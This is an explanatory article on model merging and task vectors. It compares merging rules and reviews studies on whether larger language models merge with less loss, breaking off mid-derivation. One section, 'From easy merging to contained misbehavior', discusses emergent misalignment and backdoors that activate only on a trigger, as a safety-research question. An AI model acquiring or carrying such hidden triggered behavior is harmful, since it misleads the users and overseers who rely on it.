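# Model merging and task vectors as evidence that larger models store fine-tuned behaviors separately

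## Fine-tuning, task vectors and model merging

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. It works on language models if they all began as copies of the same model. Developers use it to combine skills that they trained separately. Several studies have found that merging reduces performance less in larger models, and some researchers suspect that larger models store the effects of different fine-tunes more separately in their weights. If so, an unwanted behavior learned in training might also be stored separately from the model's other behaviors, which would matter for safety.

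### Weights, experts and task vectors

A language model is a function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Its weights are the numbers that determine what the function computes, and a model has anywhere from under a billion to a trillion or more of them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error on the training data. Most training happens in one long run on general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter run afterwards on material chosen for a purpose, such as worked solutions to math problems. It can also use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely.

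The model from which the fine-tuning starts is the base model, even if it has already had some general instruction training of its own. A copy fine-tuned on one task or domain is an expert. Write $\theta_0$ for the base model's weights, taken as one very long list of numbers, and $\theta_i$ for those of expert $i$. The task vector is the difference between the two lists, entry by entry:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$$

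Each entry in a task vector is the signed change that fine-tuning made to one weight. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that these changes usually stay within 0.002 of zero after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but can quickly reach around 0.03 with further pre-training on large amounts of text.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced task vectors as things to calculate with. Adding $\lambda\tau_i$ to the base model gives back the expert exactly when $\lambda = 1$, and a half-strength version of it when $\lambda = 0.5$. The more surprising part was that task vectors from different experts could go into the same model. The team fine-tuned image classifiers on eight tasks, from reading traffic signs to sorting satellite pictures, and added the results together. They scored each merged model by normalized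 performance, its accuracy divided by that of the expert for the task, so that 100% means nothing lost. Pairs of task vectors kept 98.9% on average, and the best model made from all eight kept 91.2%. (The same paper also subtracted task vectors to weaken a behavior.)

All of this depends on the models sharing a starting point. Reordering the hidden units in a layer of a neural network, and adjusting the connections to match, doesn't change what the network computes. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that two networks trained from scratch end up with unrelated orderings, so averaging them mixes unrelated units. Experts fine-tuned from one base model inherit its ordering. They also tend to stay in the same low-loss region of weight space, so interpolating between the weights of two experts usually gives a working model.

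### The four common rules

Most merging rules have the same outline: start at the base model, do something to each task vector, and add a scaled combination of the results. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, write it for $k$ experts as

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\,\Psi(\tau_i)$$

where $\Psi$ stands for whatever a rule does to a task vector beforehand and the $\alpha_i$ are the scaling factors.

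Averaging does nothing beforehand. It takes the mean of the experts' weights, which is the same as adding the mean of their task vectors to the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tau_i$$

Task arithmetic, the rule of Ilharco and colleagues, frees the scale from the number of experts:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tau_i$$

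Practitioners choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on held-out data. Without such data, 0.4 is a common default. The difference from averaging grows with the number of experts. Averaging eight experts applies each task vector at one-eighth of its strength, while $\lambda = 0.4$ applies each at more than three times that strength.

TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", comes from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*. It has three steps. First it trims each task vector, keeping only the largest entries by absolute size (the top 20% in the standard recipe) and setting the rest to zero; call the result $\hat\tau_i$. Then, for every weight $p$, it elects a sign by adding up the surviving entries and seeing whether the total is positive or negative:

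$$\gamma^p = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\hat\tau_i^{\,p}\Big)$$

Last, it averages only the entries that agree with the elected sign. If $A^p$ is the set of experts whose entry at $p$ has that sign, the merged weight is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}^{p} = \theta_0^{p} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|A^p|}\sum_{i\in A^p}\hat\tau_i^{\,p}$$

(This fits the general formula only loosely, because what TIES does to one task vector depends on the others.)

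DARE, for "drop and rescale", is the method of Yu and colleagues. It throws away entries of a task vector at random, each with probability $p$, and enlarges the survivors to make up for the loss:

$$\hat\tau_i = \frac{(1-m_i)\odot\tau_i}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of dropping an entry, no longer the index of a weight, $m_i$ is a random list of ones (drop) and zeros (keep), and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Dividing by $1-p$ preserves the expected value of every entry, and therefore the expected output of each linear layer for a given input. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the entries, and sometimes 99%, with little effect on an expert's scores. Without the rescaling, dropping even 30 or 40% did noticeable harm. DARE only thins out the task vectors, and task arithmetic or TIES then combines them.

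### A conflict at a single weight

Suppose that fine-tuning on programming changed a certain weight by +2 and fine-tuning on translation changed the same weight by −1. (The units are arbitrary; real changes are about a thousand times smaller.) Averaging the two models changes the weight by +0.5, which is a quarter of the programming change and in the wrong direction for translation. Task arithmetic changes it by +1 at $\lambda = 1$ and by +0.4 at $\lambda = 0.4$. Both values are also smaller than the programming change and in the wrong direction for translation.

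TIES keeps only the entries whose sign has the larger total magnitude. If both entries survive the trimming, the positive total of 2 exceeds the negative total of 1, so TIES takes the mean over the programming entry alone, which is +2. At this weight, the merged vector keeps all of the programming change and none of the translation change.

DARE makes the result random. At a drop rate of one half, the +2 becomes either 0 or +4 and the −1 becomes either 0 or −2, so the sum can be −2, 0, +2 or +4. The average is +1, the same result that task arithmetic gives at full strength. A high drop rate makes direct conflicts rare. At 90%, for example, both entries survive at only one weight in a hundred, though each surviving entry is ten times its original size.

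Yadav and colleagues call such a clash of signs interference, and they use the same word for the dilution of useful changes by meaningless ones. If fine-tuning gave a weight a useful change of +2 in one expert and a meaningless drift of +0.01 in the other, averaging cuts the useful change in half, while TIES trims the drift and keeps the +2. Dealing with both problems raised scores in most of their tests. For experts built on T5-large, a text model with well under a billion weights, averaging scored 59.6, task arithmetic 73.3 and TIES 76.9. The separate experts scored 88.8 on average, about 12 points above the best of these merges.

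That sense of interference concerns weight values. Interference in behavior is the change that one task vector causes in the model's behavior on another task when both are added, and either kind can occur without the other. Yadav and colleagues found that an expert performs about as well with only the largest 20% of its changes as with all of them, so many weights could conflict with little effect on performance. They also found sign conflicts between models fine-tuned on the same task, so such conflicts do not necessarily mean that the models were trained toward different goals. Two task vectors that change none of the same weights can still interfere in behavior, because a network's later layers take the earlier layers' outputs as input. Counting conflicts is therefore a poor substitute for testing the merged model.

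### Merging in production models

Merging began as a research technique for small models and has since become a common, though not universal, step in building large ones. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is a well-documented recent example, with about 375 billion weights. The team used reinforcement learning to train five experts from one base model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following (which included answering "I don't know" when appropriate). Merging them took a few minutes.

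The team used newer rules than the four above. For the weight matrices that process every token, it combined the experts' changes to each matrix's directions (its singular vectors) and kept the strengths along those directions (its singular values) the same as in the base model. For the remaining weights it used RAM, which averages each entry over only the experts that changed it. In the example above, RAM would give +0.5 because both experts changed the weight. If the translation expert had not changed it, RAM would keep the other expert's full +2.

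| Benchmark | Base model | Expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (search) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| GDPval (knowledge work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| τ³-Banking (tool use) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| HLE (scientific reasoning) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (no expert) | 37.8 | – | 46.1 |

On banking, the merged model lost about a third of the expert's gain. On search and instruction following, it did better than the expert, so the other task vectors must have changed its behavior there too, this time for the better. These are the developer's own measurements. The released model, which scores 34.0 on the banking test, also went through a round of supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens after the merge.

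The company T-Tech also uses a merged model to handle 116 million requests a month from its internal applications (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, 2026). The model has 32 billion weights and was merged from three experts. The team chose merging because training on all the goals at once gave poor results. In a trial with a smaller model, joint training on two of the goals improved instruction following but lowered the function-calling score from 61.2 to 54.5. Cohere had already merged six experts at two separate stages of building its enterprise model (*Command A*, 2025).

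Other developers train experts separately but combine them without merging. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) cites DeepSeek-V3.2, whose developers had the experts generate sample answers and then trained a single model on them. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) proposes a similar method and argues that merging takes little compute but its results often fall short.

### From easy merging to contained misbehavior

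Besides the intended skills in these examples, fine-tuning can instill behavior that nobody wanted or that only an attacker wanted. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. A backdoor is a trained behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Both raise the question of how far a fine-tuned behavior extends beyond the situations it was trained on, and the merging results suggest an answer for large models.

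1. Larger models merge with less loss: put the same number of experts together, and the merged model stays closer to what each could do alone.
2. Therefore the fine-tuned behaviors of larger models lie in more separable directions. Task vectors are separable when each changes behavior only on its own task's inputs, even with the others added.
3. Therefore a misbehavior that a larger model learns in fine-tuning is better contained, meaning that it appears only in the situations it was trained on.

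The first step is an empirical claim, which Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, and Wang and colleagues both make outright from large experiments. The second is an explanation of the first. Yadav and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis, that base models that generalize better may have more "weight disentanglement", the formal name for separability, and a flatter loss around them. They tie this to the quality of the base model, and to instruction tuning in particular, more than to size itself. Song and Zheng treat the link between size and easy merging as unexplained. They mention two possible explanations, that larger models have more modular representations or that they simply have more room in the low-loss region for several sets of changes.

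The third step extends the explanation from skills to misbehavior. On this view, a large model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples would behave badly on inputs like those examples and normally elsewhere, so emergent misalignment should become rarer as models grow. This separation is less reassuring for backdoors, because a backdoor that works as intended already affects only inputs that contain its trigger, which makes it hard to find.

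## How well merged models keep their skills as size grows

The main evidence that larger models merge with less loss comes from *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* by Yadav and colleagues, a 2024 preprint published in a journal in 2025. Earlier studies had mostly merged a few small models. This one merged as many as eight experts, using Google's 2023 PaLM-2 language models with up to 64 billion weights. Other groups have since made smaller comparisons on other models, and most also found that larger models merge with less loss. The size of the difference depends heavily on the base model, the tasks and the scoring.

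### The PaLM-2 experiments

The team used PaLM-2 models with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights (1B, 8B, 24B and 64B). It had two base models at each size, one that was only pretrained on general text and one that was also instruction-tuned, meaning fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions. The team trained eight experts from each of the eight base models, 64 in all, on tasks such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase identification. It used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

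Next they merged between two and eight experts at a time, using averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE followed by TIES. Some tasks combine better than others, so they drew three random selections of tasks for each setting. Four sizes, two base models, four rules, three selections and four different numbers of experts make 384 merged models. (There were only eight experts per base model, so a merge of eight always has the same ingredients. The results at eight experts can't show how much the choice of tasks matters.)

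The team scored each merge by normalized performance, which on the experts' own tasks is the merged model's score over the expert's, averaged across the $k$ tasks in the merge:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{s_i(\text{merged})}{s_i(\text{expert}_i)}$$

Suppose a merge of two experts scores 60 on the first expert's task, where that expert scores 80, and 45 on the second expert's task, where that expert scores 50. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.90, so the merged model's normalized performance is their average, 0.825. Unseen tasks have no expert, so the team divided by the base model's score instead. If the base model scores 40 on an unseen task and the merged model scores 44, the result is 1.10. A value of 1 means the merged model matches the experts on trained tasks but the base model on unseen ones, so the two kinds of value shouldn't be compared with each other.

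Larger merged models did better on the tasks their experts were trained on, and their performance held up better as more experts were merged. The four merging methods gave very similar results at 64B parameters, whereas TIES had beaten averaging by 17 points on the much smaller T5-large. Merging consistently improved generalization to unseen tasks, where merges of eight large experts often did better than one model trained on all the training tasks together.

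The base model's training mattered as well as its size. At 8B, going from two experts to eight lowered normalized performance from 0.66 to 0.39 on the pretrained base model, but only from 0.91 to 0.86 on the instruction-tuned one. The two base models have the same number of weights, so extra room in the network can't explain the difference. Yadav and colleagues concluded that merging works better from a base model with good zero-shot performance, meaning one that already does tasks well without any training on them.

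The effect of size is harder to separate from the effect of base-model quality because larger models usually have better zero-shot performance too. Comparing 1B with 64B within the instruction-tuned group holds the kind of training fixed, but the 64B model is still better even before it is fine-tuned into experts. The 8B comparison varies base quality at a fixed size. The PaLM-2 experiments don't include the reverse test, which would compare a small and a large base model that start out equally good at the tasks.

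The wording of the main claim also changed between versions. The preprint's abstract stated that larger models "facilitate easier merging", while the journal's states that they "perform better when merged". The second claim is weaker because it would hold even if models of every size lost the same share of their skill in merging, as long as the larger ones started with more.

### What a ratio to the expert's score can hide

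Normalized performance counts skills the base model already had before fine-tuning. On K2-Horizon's search benchmark, the base model alone would have a normalized performance of 0.95 (59.2 against the expert's 62.5), compared with 0.46 on the banking benchmark (11.0 against 24.0). A merge that lost everything the experts had learned but kept the base model's skills would therefore look almost as good as the expert on search, but less than half as good on banking.

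The same could be happening in the 8B contrast. The table below combines the measured values for two and eight experts with invented base-model scores, given as a fraction of the experts' scores. The last two columns give the share of the fine-tuning gain that the merge would have kept.

| 8B base model | Base alone (invented) | Two experts | Eight experts | Gain kept, two | Gain kept, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
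| Pretrained | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 61% | 30% |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 55% | 30% |

With these starting points, the instruction-tuned model would be no easier to merge than the pretrained one. If it started at 0.50 instead, its eight-expert merge would have kept 72% of the gain, and the advantage would be real. The ratios 0.39 and 0.86 are therefore consistent with very different amounts of interference between the experts. Comparisons across sizes have the same problem, because a larger base model usually performs better on each task before fine-tuning, and this alone can raise the ratio.

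Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026), in *SimMerge*, used a measure that subtracts a starting point. In their experiments at Cohere, each merge combined one expert with one or more auxiliary models, which were fine-tuned for other things. They calculated how much of the distance between the auxiliary models and the expert the merge had covered on the expert's task:

$$\text{GapClosed} = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{merged}} - s_{\text{aux}}}{s_{\text{expert}} - s_{\text{aux}}}$$

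Here $s_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary models' average score. Zero means that the merge is no better at the task than models that never trained for it, and 100 means that it matches the expert. SimMerge is a small trained program that picks a merging rule based on how similar the models are. For pairs of 7B models, its merges scored 14.5% below the expert on average, a normalized performance of 0.855, but closed only 65.0% of the gap. Averaging, the best single rule, closed 41.8%. On Cohere's retrieval and tool-use tests, averaging closed −0.4%, which means that it scored slightly below the auxiliary models' average.

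This measure also has a weakness. When the expert is barely better than the auxiliary models, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in the scores cause large errors in the result. Reporting the base model's score next to the other two is probably safest.

A merged model can have normalized performance well above zero even if it does no better than guessing. In *CABS+*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) merged two experts built on RoBERTa, a small text model. With one existing method, the merged model got 47.3% on a test of whether one text follows from another, where guessing between the two possible answers would get about 50%. The expert had scored 79.4%, so the merged model's normalized performance on the task, its score divided by the expert's, was still 0.60.

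### Comparisons on other models

PaLM-2 and the code for its evaluations are closed, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *MergeBench* and built an open alternative with Llama models at 3B and 8B and Gemma models at 2B and 9B. They used the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of each, which gave them eight base models. They fine-tuned each base model into five separate experts, one each for instruction following, math, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. These tasks are harder and more varied than the PaLM-2 tasks.

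All eight merging rules tested had higher normalized performance on the larger models in both families. With pretrained base models, the best rules reached about 80% at 2B and 3B, while most merges exceeded 90% at 8B and 9B. Merges from instruction-tuned base models exceeded 90% even at the small sizes, so most of the room for improvement with size was in the pretrained models. This fits the PaLM-2 results at 8B, which went from poor to good with instruction tuning alone.

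The MergeBench comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size on math, because the 8B and 9B math experts had an extra round of reinforcement learning that the smaller ones didn't get. Merging rules also still gave different results at this scale. DARE tended to rank lower on the larger models, and RegMean, which matches the merged model's internal activations to the experts', lost the advantage it had on small ones. If the choice of rule stops mattering at some size, as it did for PaLM-2, that size is probably above 9B, at least for tasks like these.

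Bolton and colleagues compared models much further apart in size, at 7B and 111B. At each size they merged one expert with two auxiliary models, testing 145 combinations at 7B and 100 at 111B. When SimMerge chose the merge rule and order, the merged model scored 16.0% below the expert at 7B and 7.8% below at 111B.

The merged model beat the auxiliary models by 17.7% at 7B and by 42.7% at 111B. If the better ratio at 111B came only from a higher starting point, this lead should have shrunk, but it more than doubled. If these averages are treated as results from a single task, the merges closed roughly 44% of the gap at 7B and 78% at 111B, though the conversion is rough because averaging percentages over tasks doesn't preserve such relationships. Of all the size comparisons here, this one is the hardest to explain by what the models could do without merging.

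The evidence at 111B is limited because the 100 combinations came from only 18 fine-tuned models, so they overlap a lot. Fixed merging rules also did much worse than SimMerge at that size: averaging lost 14.5%, TIES 13.9%, and SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, 12.4%. These three losses are close to one another, as the PaLM-2 results would suggest.

Some of that difference may come from the order of merging. The team merged three models in two steps with equal weights at each step. With averaging, the last model merged keeps half of its fine-tuning change, and the other two keep a quarter each. In the 7B experiments, SimMerge's choice of order closed 47 percentage points more of the gap on code than a random order did. When a program picks the order, a comparison between model sizes therefore depends partly on how well it picks.

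### The CABS+ comparison

At the largest model size, Liu and colleagues' merged model did better than the experts. They measured this with the Relative Synergy Score, which is the merged model's average score minus the experts' average, as a percentage of the experts' average. It is nearly the same as normalized performance minus 1, except that it averages the scores before dividing.

| Measure | 7B | 13B | 70B |
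|---|---|---|---|
| Merged model's average | 84.20 | 87.45 | 91.35 |
| Experts' average | 85.10 | 87.50 | 90.20 |
| Relative Synergy Score | −1.06% | −0.06% | +1.28% |

These numbers have very little support. There is one comparison per size, with no range or error estimate, and the main text leaves the experimental settings to a supplement. It doesn't name the models or tasks behind the three comparisons or give the number of merges. Elsewhere, it names four language models, two at 7B and two much smaller. The team evaluated every configuration three times, which reduces noise in the scoring but doesn't show whether other experts or tasks would give the same trend.

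The difference between 7B and 70B is only 2.3 percentage points, which could easily come from the choice of models. Other results in the same paper vary far more even when size isn't a factor. Merging an instruction-following expert with a math expert led to a loss of 14.06%, while merging two experts on recognizing paraphrases led to a gain of 0.73%. Merging two sentiment experts produced a small gain when both had trained on customer and film reviews, but a loss of 7.32% when one had trained on financial news. Plain task arithmetic left one pair of 7B models 0.4% below the best single-model scores and another pair 7.1% below.

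Liu and colleagues explain their trend by "knowledge decoupling". They propose that larger models store task-specific knowledge in more distinct and "potentially near-orthogonal" subspaces (sets of weight directions nearly at right angles to each other) and have spare weights that make up for any damage. This is a conjecture, since they report no angles between task vectors at 7B, 13B or 70B, and no other measure of separation across the three sizes.

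In another experiment, the paper does measure a related quantity, the percentage of changed weights that experts share. As the team raised the learning rate (the size of each training step), this overlap fell steadily from 85.3% to 31.9%, but accuracy after merging peaked at an overlap of 45.4% and then declined. Less overlap did not reliably make merging easier, so even if larger models had less of it, that wouldn't be enough to explain their better merges.

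### Results without a clear trend

The three comparisons that found a size effect look like this when expressed as normalized performance:

| Comparison | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, pretrained, best rules | about 80% (2B and 3B) | over 90% (8B and 9B) |
| Bolton and colleagues, chosen rule and order | 84.0% (7B) | 92.2% (111B) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98.9% (7B) | 101.3% (70B) |

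The columns don't form a single curve. Liu and colleagues' 7B model kept more of its experts' skills than Bolton and colleagues' 111B model, which must be because the tasks, experts and rules differed. Size seems to matter within a given setup, but it doesn't predict how a merge will turn out in another. Wang and colleagues measured loss instead and found the same trend. With nine experts merged, the loss was 0.739 at 0.5B and 0.430 at 32B, although larger models also have lower loss without merging.

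*Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) found no effect of size. The team fine-tuned Llama models for different human languages at 3B and 8B, merged them at each size, and compared the result with a model trained on all the languages together. At 3B, the merged model was about equal to the jointly trained one on summarization (0.826 against 0.831) and slightly behind on sentiment analysis. The 8B model had shown the same pattern, and the team called merging "size agnostic".

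This result is only weak evidence against a trend with size. The two model sizes are too close together to show much of a trend, and the merged models were compared with joint training rather than with separate experts. The tasks were also the same in every language, so the experts' weight changes may have conflicted little. Where merging loses almost no performance at 3B, a larger model can't reduce that loss by much.

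*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) reports a worse result: every model lost substantial performance when several experts were merged, regardless of model size, architecture or merging rule. One test used 25 groups of experts fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. In two thirds of the groups, the worst loss was above 30%, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original models.

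These figures describe the worst case, while most of the size comparisons average over tasks, so both can be right. If seven experts in a merge keep 95% of their scores and the eighth keeps 40%, the average is still 88%. That average may be fine for someone who wants a generally capable model, but it hides the eighth expert's loss, which is a problem for the idea that each fine-tune has its own separate place in the weights.

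Larger models can also run into a limit on how many can be merged. *Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher–Rao Manifold* (2026) combined 2 to 11 versions of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. Several common merging rules worked at first, then collapsed abruptly at around five models and did not recover as more were added. The paper's own rule stayed stable up to 11. The choice of rule could therefore determine whether a merge worked at all at 14B, whereas Yadav and colleagues found that different rules gave similar results at 64B. However, the Qwen versions were a mixed collection, and some had moved further from each other than experts from a single controlled experiment would.

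*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to showing the opposite trend. It covers merges of fine-tuned models of varied origin, using Llama at 3B and 8B and Qwen at 4B and 8B. At every size, most merging rules kept the merged model close to the base model, generally at a distance below 50 in weight space. Iso-C and TSV-M, two rules that split the weight changes into singular vectors and singular values, often moved the smaller models by 100 to 300 and the 8B models by more than 300. The researchers linked these large moves to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of the base model's abilities.

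The larger distances at 8B don't necessarily mean more harm, because the distance adds up changes across all the weights. If every weight changes by the same typical amount, an 8B model moves about 1.6 times as far as a 3B model. A fair comparison would divide each distance by the length of the base model's weight vector, or measure forgetting at each size directly.

Size comparisons also have to control for training length. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) merged T5 text models of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights after different amounts of fine-tuning. At all three sizes, the merged model was best when the fine-tuned models had trained for an intermediate number of steps. The same happened with image classifiers. The individual classifiers averaged 88.4% accuracy after 256 steps and 90.0% after 2,048, but merging the 256-step classifiers with task arithmetic,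 TIES or DARE gave about 3% higher accuracy than merging the 2,048-step ones.

Stopping the experts' training early raises normalized performance for two reasons: the merged model's score goes up and the experts' scores go down. If the best stopping point differs between sizes, training every expert for the same number of steps can make one size look easier to merge than another. Ruling this out would require testing several training lengths at each size and reporting the raw scores of the base model, the experts and the merged model.

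## The scaling law for the loss of merged models

The largest study of how merging changes with model size measures loss instead of benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) made more than 10,500 merged models and fitted a single formula to their losses. Larger models are easier to merge in the sense that Wang and colleagues give the phrase, but almost the same improvement with size appears in single experts without merging.

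### The experiment and the formula

The team used Qwen2.5, a family of open models, at seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B. From each base model it trained nine experts with identical settings, one each in algebra, analysis, discrete mathematics, geometry, number theory, biology, chemistry, physics and programming. Then it merged every possible set of $k$ experts, for $k$ from 1 to 9. For models above 8B, it merged only a random sample of these sets. With averaging, a merge of one expert is that expert.

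The loss is cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each actual next token in held-out text. A loss of 0.739 corresponds to a typical probability of 48%, and a loss of 0.430 to 65%.

For each $k$, the team averaged the loss over all sets of $k$ experts. At $k=1$, the algebra loss is an average over nine experts, eight of which were trained on something other than algebra. The experts' coefficients in a merge also always add up to the same total, 1 for averaging and 0.8 even for task arithmetic, so adding an expert lowers the coefficients of those already in it.

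In this setup the average loss falls as $k$ grows, quickly at first and then slowly, with about 90% of the improvement reached by six experts. The team describes it with this formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid N,k] = L_* + B N^{-\beta} + \frac{A_0 N^{-\gamma}}{k+b}$$

$N$ is the number of weights in billions. $L_*$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinitely many experts. $B$ sets how much loss a smaller model adds, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that added loss shrinks as the model grows. $A_0$ and $\gamma$ do the same for the extra loss from merging only a few experts, and $b$ is a small offset that adjusts the curve at low $k$. The first two terms together are the floor, $L_\infty(N)$. The last term is the tail, and its numerator, $A(N) = A_0 N^{-\gamma}$, is the tail's amplitude.

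For biology, with averaging, the fitted values are $L_* = 0.639$, $B = 0.620$, $\beta = 0.372$, $A_0 = 0.159$, $b = 0.023$ and a $\gamma$ of practically zero. The predicted biology loss for nine merged experts at 32B is

$$0.639 + 0.620 \times 32^{-0.372} + \frac{0.159}{9.023} = 0.639 + 0.171 + 0.018 \approx 0.83$$

At 0.5B the middle term is 0.803 instead of 0.171, and the prediction is 1.46. The tail is 0.018 at both sizes.

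When models are merged by averaging, the formula accounts for 98 to 99% of the variation in loss in every domain. The team also found that loss as a function of $k$ has the same shape for Llama models at 3B and 8B.

### How much the floor and the tail contribute

The average loss of the nine-expert merges fell by 42% from the 0.5B to the 32B models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to both parts of the formula, since larger models have a lower floor and, on their reading, a smaller tail. The table shows the losses calculated from their fitted values for each domain, averaged over all nine domains, with the measured losses underneath.

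| Loss, averaged over nine domains | 0.5B | 32B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (from the fit) | 0.727 | 0.421 | −0.306 |
| Tail at nine experts (from the fit) | 0.0094 | 0.0088 | −0.0006 |
| Nine experts merged, measured | 0.739 | 0.430 | −0.309 |
| Single experts, measured | 0.816 | 0.493 | −0.323 |

The floor accounts for about 99.8% of the predicted fall in loss. The tail necessarily contributes little at nine experts because the formula divides its amplitude by roughly nine. But even at $k=1$, where nearly the full amplitude remains, the tail's shrinkage accounts for only about 1% of the fitted improvement from 0.5B to 32B.

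Wang and colleagues call the amplitude "flat-to-decreasing" with size, and in most domains it is closer to flat. The exception is programming, where it falls from 0.090 to 0.051 in the fit used for the table. In their separate fit of amplitude against size for five of the domains, size explained 56% of the variation for programming and about 1% or less for algebra, analysis, biology and chemistry. The good fit of the whole formula doesn't show how amplitude depends on size, because most of the variation it explains comes from the floor.

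The amplitude also determines how many experts a merge needs to get close to the floor. A programming merge needs eight experts at 0.5B and five at 32B to come within 0.01 of the floor. A biology merge needs about 18 at either size, which is twice as many as the team had.

Even the direction of the trend with model size depends on the merging rule. With averaging, going from one expert to nine lowered the loss by 0.077 at 0.5B and 0.063 at 32B, so the gap that the tail describes was smaller in the larger model. With DARE, going from one expert to eight lowered the loss by 0.035 at 0.5B, 0.057 at 32B and 0.039 at 72B.

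### Whether a lower loss means less interference

Wang and colleagues call a model "easier to merge" if its loss is lower at the same number of experts and it needs fewer experts to get close to the loss floor. Any better base model can satisfy the first condition, however the experts interact. The second condition concerns the tail, which barely changes in most domains.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts have a loss of 0.60 on their own domains in a small model and 0.30 in a large one, and that merging adds 0.10 in both. The merged losses are 0.70 and 0.40. The larger model's merged loss is 43% lower, much like the real result, although merging raised the loss by the same amount in both.

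The single-expert losses show that something like this happened. They fell by 0.323 between 0.5B and 32B, slightly more than the losses of the nine-expert merges. A single expert contains no other task vector to interfere with it, so reduced interference can't explain its improvement. Most of the headline result must come from larger models being better at predicting text in these domains.

The single-expert average is still the wrong baseline for measuring interference, because most of the scores in it come from experts tested outside their own domains. A better baseline is the relevant expert's own score, which Bolton and colleagues used. The choice of baseline can reverse a result, as some of Wang and colleagues' own tests show. They merged five 8B Llama experts and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The average score rose from 0.369 for single experts to 0.679 for the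 merge of all five. But the best single expert scored 0.835, so someone who wanted a math model would have done better with that expert than with the merge.

At 3B, the best GSM8K expert scored 0.682 and the five-way merge scored 0.334, which is 49% of the expert's score. The larger merge kept 81%. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the 3B merge kept 66% of the best expert's score and the larger merge kept 46%. These two comparisons bear more directly on interference than the loss curves do, but they give opposite results for the effect of size.

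Another measurement bears directly on interference. The team used DARE to add experts to a merge one at a time and recorded how the loss in each domain changed. If the experts were separable, a new expert would affect only its own domain. At 32B, however, adding the physics expert lowered the chemistry loss by 0.068 on average, while adding the geometry expert raised it by 0.020. Dilution alone can't explain the difference, since any added expert dilutes the others.

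These effects across domains did not fade as the models grew. Adding a math expert lowered the loss in the sciences by an average of 0.014 at 7B but raised it by an average of 0.013 at 32B. Adding a science expert raised the math loss by 0.003 at 7B and by 0.005 at 32B. The changes are small, and some of the harm probably comes from dilution. Wang and colleagues report a slightly sharper contrast between related and unrelated domains at larger sizes.

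### Where the tail comes from

The theory behind the formula explains why the tail shrinks in proportion to $1/k$. It treats each task vector as a random draw from a population of possible fine-tunes. The population has a mean, $\mu$, and a covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which describes how much the changes to each weight vary between experts and how the variations in different weights go together. If the experts' weights in the merge add up to $c$, the merged model is

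$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \frac{c}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tau_i = \theta_0 + c\mu + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which this particular set of experts misses the population mean. Each expert contributes a deviation with covariance $(c/k)^2\Sigma$. For independent draws these add up, and $k$ of them make $c^2\Sigma/k$. Merging four experts instead of one therefore cuts the variance to a quarter.

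The next step is a second-order expansion of the loss around the average merge, $\theta_0 + c\mu$. With $a$ for the slope of the loss there and $H$ for its Hessian, the matrix that describes its curvature,

$$L(\theta_0 + c\mu + \varepsilon) \approx L(\theta_0 + c\mu) + a^\top\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon$$

Now average over all possible draws. The middle term disappears because $\varepsilon$ is zero on average. The last term stays, because near the bottom of a valley a step in either direction leads uphill. Its average is

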